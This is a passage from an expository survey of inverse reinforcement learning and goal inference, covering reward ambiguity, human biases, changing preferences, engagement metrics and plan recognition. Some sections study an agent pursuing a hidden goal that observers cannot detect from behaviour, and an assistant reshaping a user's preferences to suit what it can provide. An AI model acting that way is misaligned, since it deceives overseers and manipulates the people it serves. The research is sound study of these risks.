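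One test used 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version of the algorithm without the opening cycle did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. This version often picked unsolvable mazes. With every goal out of reach, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the squares without goals were all worth the same. Watching the parent on a day when the nursery is closed would help for the same reason.

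Another test measured the worst loss of reward across 1,000 new environments, after 100 demonstrations from a varied training set:

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Active choice, without the opening cycle | 0.126 |
| Active choice, full method | 0.136 |
| Environments in turn | 0.196 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 0.200 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 0.244 |

A reward inferred from a single environment therefore transferred worse than a copy of the expert's behaviour. This casts some doubt on the idea that rewards carry over to new conditions better than copied behaviour does.

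The experts in these tests were simulated, followed the assumed model exactly, and acted in small environments. Some error also remains in a new environment if it depends on parts of the reward that cannot be learned from any of the available environments. The approach suits a driving simulator or a robotics laboratory, where conditions are easy to change. A personal assistant cannot reroute buses to study a parent's goals, but it can learn from diversions that happen anyway.

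### Restricting the reward

Researchers can also shrink the set by assuming something about the reward. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state, which identifies the rewards of all the others, and Kang sets out the proof. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can express. But it can still select the wrong reward for predicting what happens after a change. Collecting the child is the only action at the nursery, so setting the rewards for collecting the child and staying in to zero selects the journey reward. The method is safer when the observer knows the fixed amount, such as the price of a replacement engine.

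Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that this identifies the reward up to a constant if actions have predictable results and the states are suitably linked. The parent's choices would violate this assumption. The bus and the bicycle lead to the same place, so a reward for states alone could not explain why the parent takes the bus almost three times as often as the bicycle.

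Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that change over time, which make the ambiguity worse because it can arise again at every step. They look for the explanation with the fewest changes or the fewest features. To find the fewest changes, their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain it. It provably finds the minimum, but it would make a person whose goals change often look steadier than they are.

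### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Observing several imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward. If a parent who always cycles falls short by at most 3, the observer can discard any reward under which cycling is 5 worse than the best option. Each demonstrator adds such a constraint, and only rewards that satisfy every constraint remain.

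Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. The set can shrink to rewards under which the true best behaviour is optimal, even if no demonstrator came close to that behaviour. This requires the demonstrators' shortcomings to be varied enough that, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator falls short by more than their assumed limit. A constant reward always remains in the set because nobody falls short under it, so the method needs extra rules to avoid choosing one. The limits must also be accurate, because the observer may discard the true reward if they are too strict.

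### Prediction when the goal is known

Knowing someone's goal may not be enough to predict what they will do in new conditions, because their actions also depend on what they expect those actions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for AI agents. The observer can see the outcome that the agent is trying to maximise but not the agent's model of cause and effect. The paper assumes that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the familiar environment, and that the agent always makes the decision it expects to be best.

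In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had. The old data contain no evidence about how the other 60% would respond at that level. Two causal models fit those data equally well:

| Chance of a good outcome with the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
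|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second causal model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has watched the AI treat any number of the original patients still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test, based only on observed data, for whether an observer can rule out any decision after a known change of this kind. Here the test rules out neither treatment. The AI might believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4, or that treatment 0 is worse by as much as 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Observations from more environments tighten these limits. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer has no information about how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

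The limits widen if the agent's model is slightly wrong even in familiar conditions. If its probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, the limits move to about 0.55 and 0.88. They also widen if the agent is pursuing a hidden goal that only tends to agree with the visible one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, behaviour places no limit on what the agent might prefer.

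## Human error, inconsistency and change

More than one goal can fit a person's behaviour even if the observer knows exactly how the person chooses, and in practice observers don't know exactly how people choose. People procrastinate, forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation in regular ways, which the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture because it treats errors as random. This mismatch between an assumed model of how people act and how they actually act is called misspecification.

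*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy. An observer unaware of it cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who blames impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

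### Christiano's "easy" problem

More data alone may not solve this. In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

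The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a more accurate model of behaviour would add nothing. An assistant that copied the table would also miss the student's deadline. To do better, it has to know which parts of the student's behaviour are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. This is why Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". Standard machine learning methods cannot produce that model, because they reward accurate prediction, and two models can predict equally well but classify different actions as mistakes.

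Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. The error model's accuracy also matters much less if the machine only has to match an expert.

If the argument is right, inferring goals is harder than carrying out steps because ordinary progress in AI may not be enough to solve it. Christiano expected such progress to produce systems that predict people well and emulate experts, but saw no reason to expect it to produce an account of which human choices are mistakes. There may be no correct account, and cognitive science might eventually show that the question was badly defined.

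### One policy, several readings

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) turned this concern into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a function that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer knows the person's policy π exactly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

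The theorem states that every reward function belongs to some pair that fits. To prove it, take a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. Three extreme pairs fit the student's behaviour, or anyone else's:

| Reading | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else |
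| Anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

All three explanations predict the student's behaviour perfectly, but they imply different kinds of help. If the student is fully rational, missing the deadline was the right choice and the assistant should do the same. If the student is anti-rational, the assistant should do anything except what the student would do. If the student is indifferent, nothing the assistant does matters.

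Sensible explanations have a similar problem, because each has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. For example, one explanation might be that the student wants to meet deadlines but underestimates the work. The opposite explanation reverses the reward function, so that the student wants to miss deadlines, and also reverses the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same under both explanations.

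Watching the student in other environments helps with potential shaping, but not with this problem. The planner can be any function, so some planner will fit whatever the student does in each new environment. Whatever policy an assistant follows, under at least one of the remaining reward functions its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss.

### What the simplicity argument shows

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A very short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so a description of the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three extreme pairs need only a description of the policy and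 a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the simplest possible. The mirror image of a sensible pair is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a preference for simplicity cannot rule out the extreme readings or tell a reward function from its opposite. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible reading is more complex than the extreme ones. For example, the sensible reading has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person. If the conjecture is true, an observer who prefers simple explanations will favour the extreme readings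 over the sensible one.

The proof also assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little code. This is a mild assumption, but someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the correct pair.

Goal inference is still possible, since people judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are not learned from observation alone. Assuming that people usually do something reasonable for their goals is enough to rule out the anti-rational student. The practical question is which assumptions to give a machine, and how accurate they need to be.

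### Modelling a particular bias

One option is to describe a known bias mathematically and include it in the inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k sets how steeply the value falls.

Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. Suppose k is 1, so that a reward's value is divided by one plus the delay in minutes. A doughnut worth 6 is three minutes away and a meal at a vegetarian café worth 10 is five minutes away. The doughnut counts for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so the person sets off for the café. Two minutes later, the doughnut counts for 6/2 = 3 and the meal for 10/4 = 2.5, so the person now prefers the doughnut. With an ordinary discount γ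 this reversal could not happen, because both values would grow by the same factor as the person walked.

A naive person doesn't foresee the reversal, walks past the doughnut shop and gives in, while a sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the person's preferences, the strength of the discounting and whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

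In one test, a fictional character ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at the café on a third, after taking the long way round. A model without the bias inferred that the character preferred doughnuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the character preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven points, so this may not be a majority. A separate experiment with 120 people gave clearer support. After seeing the character choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both the naive and the sophisticated route.

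People's judgements are an imperfect standard because everyone could be making the same mistake, and Evans and colleagues themselves called for an alternative. The approach also requires someone to identify each bias first. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats imperfect memory in a similar way, but it assumes that the observer knows how the environment works, and its memory model is probably too simple for realistic cases. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues model people who plan a little, act and then plan again, which lets a machine infer a goal even from a plan that fails.

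### Learning the biases from data

If a machine could learn how people plan, nobody would have to list people's biases. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model the planner. They inferred a reward function by adjusting it until the network's output matched the demonstrations.

The theorem implies that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tested two versions that each added another assumption. In one, the observer knows the true rewards in some of the tasks and learns the person's biases from those. In the other, the observer assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts as an optimal planner and then adapts.

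They tested both versions on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. One simulated person was optimal and five had a bias, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. Each also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that an agent would collect by planning with the inferred reward function, averaged over the six simulated people in each group.

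| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes a near-optimal person | 96% | 48% |

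Learning did at least as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues were still lukewarm about it, because the network's imprecision as a planner lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That is true for people who act without noise, for whom the exact planner did best. But for noisy people, the exact planner lost about half of the available reward, and the gain from learning far outweighed the loss from imprecise planning.

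The network with no starting assumption was the best at predicting what people would do but recovered almost nothing about their goals, a result close to what Christiano warned about. For the optimal person, it predicted 72% of actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started as an optimal planner.

### Other evidence about mistakes

Assistants can sometimes get the kind of evidence that helped in these tests. A game has a published score, and a student may state the deadline. People also express regret, correct themselves and give others advice that they don't follow themselves.

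The theorem also applies to these statements, because a complete table of what a person would do includes everything the person would say. The observer still has to assume that "I wish I had started earlier" expresses a real preference. This assumption seems much safer than most assumptions about how people plan, but it isn't perfectly safe. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

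Some choices look like mistakes only because the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that records often leave out something the decision-maker could see. For example, a doctor's choice of treatment may seem poor only because nobody wrote down how ill the patient looked. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's choices look optimal. If a small change is enough, it may be wiser to suspect that the record is incomplete than that the doctor made a mistake.

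### When mistakes reveal more

An error can be more informative than a correct decision. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who needs to merge into a lane. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they like driving fast, so the manoeuvre doesn't reveal that preference. A driver who plans only a short way ahead tries to overtake if they like speed and merges if they don't care about it, so their choice does reveal it.

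In one simulation, an observer tried to infer which of four possible reward functions a driver had. The observer gained only 0.3% of the information needed to identify the right one when the driver planned seven steps ahead, but about half when the driver planned three steps ahead. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of bias tested made inference more accurate, at some strength, than perfect rationality did.

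This works only if the observer models the bias. An observer who assumed that short-sighted people were Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one who ignored their behaviour and relied only on the prior. In many cases, though, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rationality. The people were all simulated, partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the answer.

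### How accurate the model needs to be

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in this particular way.

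The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence measures how much the two sets of choice probabilities differ, and the constant c is larger when the assumption holds more strongly. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error. The assumption often seems reasonable, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

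The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position. As the researchers changed the observer's model from a near-perfect pilot to one closer to how these people played, the error in the inferred position shrank steadily. This is reassuring, but the position was a single number, and a goal with many parts could leave more room for error.

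Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward numbers, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for success are numerically close but encourage opposite behaviour. Their measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had considered only whether the inferred reward was equivalent to the true one, which treats small and large errors alike.

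An agent that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can badly misjudge how much someone values a future result. Suppose someone is just willing to give up a reward of 10 today for a result in 100 days. The result must be worth about 27 to them if their daily discount factor is 0.99, but about 75 if it is 0.98.

Potential shaping can make the error much worse, because its terms cancel only at the right discount. Suppose the parent travelling to the nursery has a true discount of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. A reward of 890 for taking the bus and about −990 for collecting the child fits the observer's data, since 890 − 0.89 × 990 ≈ 9. At the true discount, the same trip is worth 890 − 0.9 × 990 = −1, so these rewards imply that the parent should stay at home. A sensible prior would exclude such large rewards, which is one reason to treat this as a worst case.

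Villin and colleagues report a milder effect for their method of choosing environments. If the expert falls short of the assumed model, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. Villin and colleagues measure how well an agent performs with the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate ask whether the reward ranks every policy correctly, including policies that no sensible agent would follow, and an assistant may not need the whole ranking. Better models of people usually seem to help, but nobody can guarantee that a good model is good enough for a particular person.

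### People who are still learning what they like

A person may choose badly because they don't yet know what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system has to infer this person's preferences while the person is still discovering them.

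The results depend on how the person learns. If the person is a no-regret learner, their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then find the person's favourite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 and the person's choices over a year fall short of the best by a total of 12, the observer's guesses will fall short by a total of at most 13.

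If someone settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, their choices give no further evidence about whether they prefer comedies or documentaries. No method can guarantee recovering those other preferences, so if thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, a recommendation system would have no reliable basis for choosing what to offer.

A person may instead become Boltzmann-rational as they learn. They still occasionally choose other genres, and they choose the ones they like more often. An observer can recover the whole reward function by counting these choices if the person's estimates become accurate quickly enough and the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards. As with the short-sighted driver, the person's continued imperfect choices make their preferences easier to infer.

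### When people don't want what they choose

The discussion so far has assumed that people make mistakes but have one stable set of preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan drop this assumption. They model a media platform's user as having an impulsive System 1 and a deliberate System 2. The user consumes the next item whenever System 1 wants it, and System 2 decides only when System 1 doesn't. The platform aims to make the user better off, as judged by System 2, but it can observe only engagement, meaning how much the user consumes.

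In a simplified version, a user gets 3 units of value from each of the first ten videos and nothing from later ones, but could get 1 unit by spending the time for each video on something else. Ideally, the user would stop after ten videos. But after the tenth video and each later one, there is a probability p that an impulse leads the user to watch another.

| Platform | Average videos watched | Net gain to the user |
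|---|---|---|
| Ten good videos, p = 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Ten good videos, p = 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| Eighteen good videos, p = 0.5 | 19 | 35 |

A platform that makes its videos more compulsive can get the same rise in engagement as one that finds more good videos, but it harms the user instead of helping. Even a well-intentioned platform cannot distinguish these changes using average viewing alone. If p rose to 0.96, visiting at all would leave the user worse off, and a user who foresaw this would stay away. Engagement would not collapse until the platform had become that bad.

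Defenders of preference inference can reply that the platform has the wrong data and the wrong model. It could look at whether users return, what they choose when they plan ahead, and what they say they want. An observer who models both systems could try to separate impulses from considered preferences, much as Evans and colleagues did with doughnuts and the café. But treating System 2 as the person's true self is a normative assumption, and it would be a poor one for someone who plans every hour of the day and is happiest when an impulse interrupts the plan.

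### The Twitter experiment

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. They recruited about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. Each user rated tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and the most recent tweets from the accounts they followed.

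Of the political tweets that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people wanted, but it was misleading for political content.

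The researchers also examined what would happen if the feed ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it could have strengthened echo chambers by showing people less from the other side. Ranking by stated preferences still involves inferring what people want, but from different evidence. That evidence has its own biases, since people may describe the feed they think they ought to want. The experiment covered one platform over a short period, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

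### Preferences that the assistant can change

An assistant can also change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by treating the person's reward function as part of the state and letting the machine's actions alter it. It is hard to judge whether a change was good because different versions of the person may disagree.

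Suppose someone runs for fun, and a fitness assistant can turn them into a competitive runner who cares about rankings:

| | A year of casual running | A year of competitive running |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the casual runner | 5 | 2 |
| Value to the competitive runner | 1 | 10 |

If the assistant maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment, it will turn a casual runner into a competitive one, because the competitive runner's satisfaction is 10 and the casual runner's is 5. It will do the same if it judges by the person's final preferences. In both cases, the assistant does better by changing the person to suit what it can provide, even though the casual runner would object.

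Judging by the person's initial preferences prevents this, but if the runner becomes competitive for reasons unrelated to the assistant, it will keep arranging casual runs that are now worth only 1 to them. The assistant could instead make only changes that every version of the person would approve, but then it might do almost nothing, because most long-term help changes people a little.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Making the assistant plan only a short way ahead helps somewhat, since it then has less to gain from changing people to get later rewards, but it can still change them by accident.

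An assistant still needs to infer the runner's preferences, because otherwise it could not notice that it was changing them. For many requests, such as booking a flight, preferences will hardly change before the task is finished. When they do change, inference cannot settle whether the runner's earlier or later preferences should take priority.

### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even stable preferences are a poor representation of what people value. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone may visit a friend in hospital out of kindness, duty or guilt, and each motive calls for different help if the visit becomes impossible.

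Some values may have no common scale. A person might be unable to rank a career in music against one in law. If the two were equally valuable to them, a slightly higher salary in law would decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function has to give each career a number, so it must rank one higher or treat them as equal. An algorithm that observed the person hesitating would probably infer that the careers were equal, and an assistant could then recommend law because it paid slightly more.

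Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It requires only that preferences be consistent with one another, and a cruel person's preferences can meet that requirement. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

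The best defence of preference inference is that such roles still require it. A travel agent can follow every professional standard and still book a bad holiday if they don't know whether the client prefers the sea or the mountains. The agent can learn from the standards not to exploit a client's impulses, and when to ask instead of guessing, but not what the client prefers. A reward function may also summarise someone's hotel preferences well, even if it would be a bad summary of what they value in life.

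## Inferring a goal from actions as they happen

The methods described so far mostly work from a complete record of what someone did. An assistant usually has to estimate the goal while the person is still acting and help is still useful. It starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates the probabilities after every action. The difficult part is judging how well an unfinished sequence of actions fits each goal.

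### From plan libraries to planners

Early plan-recognition programs compared people's actions with a library of plans, such as Kautz's steps for hunting and for robbing a bank. Someone usually had to write the library by hand. This approach also worked poorly when a person pursued two goals at once, because a good plan for both may not be a simple combination of the separate plans.

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library of plans with a planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The designer lists the possible goals and describes what each action requires and changes, and the planner works out the plans. A goal stays on the list if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. In one example, someone starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or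 K. The observer sees them move from A to B and later from F to G. Rooms I and K each have an optimal route that includes both moves, but C doesn't, so the observer rules it out.

Under this rule, a single unnecessary detour can eliminate the true goal. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability based on a difference in cost:

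Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O)))

Here c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, and c(G, not O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that doesn't. As in the Boltzmann rule, β sets how reliably the person prefers lower-cost plans. Bayes' rule then combines P(O | G) with the prior. The planner has to solve only two problems for each goal.

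The second cost matters because an action on an efficient route to several goals can still favour one of them. Suppose someone on a grid moves one step up. Goal M is straight ahead, while L and R are ahead but off to either side. Moving up first doesn't lengthen the route to any of them. However, a person heading for M would need two extra steps to avoid that move, whereas a person heading for L or R could go sideways first without taking any extra steps. The difference Δ is therefore −2 for M and 0 for the other two. With β = 1 and equal priors, M has a probability of about 47%, and L and R have about 27% each.

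The formula uses only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't. If four equally good plans reach a goal and only one includes those actions, the formula gives the actions a probability of 50%, although someone choosing evenly among the four would take them 25% of the time. It also assumes that the person and the observer both know the starting situation completely.

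Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, someone stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. After a tenth of the moves, the true word always ranked first, but it tied with five others on average. Finding the shortest plans took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but it never ranked the true word first after a tenth of the moves, and did so only 73% of the time after all of them. The fast planner did much better at identifying whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they took and the appliances they used. It took less than two seconds, and the true meal was always among the most likely after half of the actions.

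### People's judgements in a maze

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked whether people infer goals in a similar way. They compared people's judgements with those of several versions of a model observer that does inverse planning with the Boltzmann rule.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. The researchers varied the position of one goal, the dot's path, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap, which gave 36 conditions and 99 animations. Each animation paused before the dot reached its goal, and the viewer chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were compared with it.

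The simplest version of the observer assumed one fixed goal, so it could explain a change of direction only as a mistake. A second version allowed the goal to change after any step, and a third allowed one stop on the way to the goal. The researchers also tested a rule of thumb that looked only at the latest step and favoured whichever goal the dot had just moved towards.

The version with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with a 0.25 probability that the goal would change after each step. The reason can be seen in one set of animations, in which the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it. People gave a low probability to the goal that was quickest to reach through the gap, but switched to it almost immediately if the dot then turned towards it. An observer that assumed a fixed goal would have to treat the detour as a mistake, while the best version inferred that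 the dot's goal had changed.

This is good evidence that people consider what someone would have done if they had a different goal. But the viewers could see all three possible goals and the whole maze, so the experiment didn't test how people come up with possible goals.

### A cook takes eggs and flour

Suppose an assistant in a kitchen thinks someone is equally likely to be making pancakes, a cake or an omelette. The person takes eggs and then flour. The table shows the likelihood of each action for each dish and the resulting probability of each dish.

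| | Pancakes | Cake | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of taking eggs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Probability after eggs | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of taking flour | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Probability after flour | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

After the eggs, an omelette is the best guess. The flour makes an omelette very unlikely but barely helps distinguish pancakes from cake. If the person then turns on the oven, which has a likelihood of 0.9 for a cake and 0.05 for each of the other dishes, the probability of a cake rises to 94%.

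The assistant still doesn't know whom the cake is for. Suppose that 30% of this person's cakes are for a birthday and the rest are for an ordinary weekend, and that the person bakes in the same way for both. Every action then has the same likelihood for a birthday cake as for a weekend cake, so the likelihoods cancel:

P(birthday | cake, actions) = P(birthday | cake) = 30%

Watching more of the recipe could make the assistant certain that the person is baking a cake, but it would never raise the probability of a birthday above 30%. The assistant also can't tell from the actions whether the person is baking out of affection or obligation.

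Other evidence can help if it is more likely under one purpose than another. Candles on the worktop would suggest a birthday, and a dozen eggs would suggest guests. The assistant could also learn better priors. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) describes a method that observes someone repeatedly to estimate how often they pursue each goal. In the paper's tests, the method recovered the correct frequencies. The assistant might learn that this cook usually makes pancakes on Saturdays. Learning how often the cakes are for birthdays would be harder, because the assistant would first have to find out what some of the earlier cakes were for.

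### Plans that fail

A person who wants to bake a cake may take eggs and flour, turn on the oven and then discover that there is no sugar. A method that considers only successful plans has trouble inferring this goal, because no plan that starts from that point reaches it.

Tan and colleagues handle such failures by modelling someone who plans only a limited distance ahead. The simulated person searches for a plan until reaching a randomly chosen search limit, follows the most promising partial plan, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the person acts, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It extends a guessed plan only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, so it does not have to plan all the way to every goal in advance.

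In one maze, the simulated person wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. Each key works only once. The person uses their only key on the first door and gets stuck, because they needed to collect two other keys first. The observer rules out a red gem when the person walks past the door to it, and settles on the blue gem when the person mistakenly unlocks the first door.

In a pilot study, eight people judged the goals behind ten such journeys, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of Tan and colleagues' observer and at 0.51 with those of a Bayesian IRL observer that used the Boltzmann rule. On a journey in which the person turned back for a forgotten key, the Boltzmann observer kept rating the wrong gem as the most likely goal, because it modelled turning back as a random mistake.

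The researchers also compared how often each observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a journey, and the average computing time per step:

| Problem | Limited-foresight observer | Boltzmann observer |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.6 seconds | 92%, 0.2 seconds |
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | 74%, 0.9 seconds | 33%, 154 seconds |
| Lettered blocks, 5 goals | 91%, 4.2 seconds | 56%, 64 seconds |
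| Computer intrusion, 20 goals | 87%, 28 seconds | 5%, 1,069 seconds |

The Boltzmann observer did no better than chance on the keys and the intrusions because it could not finish its calculations. When the researchers gave it in advance the states the person would visit, it scored 80% on the keys, 96% on the blocks and 100% on the intrusions. Much of its disadvantage therefore came from the amount of computation it needed, rather than from a poor model of how people behave. The limited-foresight observer also had an advantage because its model had generated the imperfect journeys used in these tests. It still did reasonably well with five real people, ranking the true goal first in 79% of cases for the keys and 73% for the blocks.

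Besides limited foresight, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) lists false beliefs, missing knowledge and unintended actions as sources of failure. If the cook wrongly believed there was sugar in the cupboard, the observer would have to infer that belief as well as the goal.

### Goals that nobody listed

Fresh pasta is also made from eggs and flour, but it wasn't on the kitchen assistant's list. The assistant therefore gave pasta a probability of zero, and watching the person roll out the dough would not change that. The probabilities of the three listed dishes would still add up to 1, and one of them might look almost certain.

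In real life, a person could be pursuing any of a large number of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that faster planning doesn't solve this problem, because an observer has to come up with a plausible goal before testing it. The paper proposes generating candidate goals from cues in the behaviour, then filtering them with inverse planning. In the kitchen, a rolling pin might suggest pasta or pastry, and the observer would then check how well each fits everything else the person has done.

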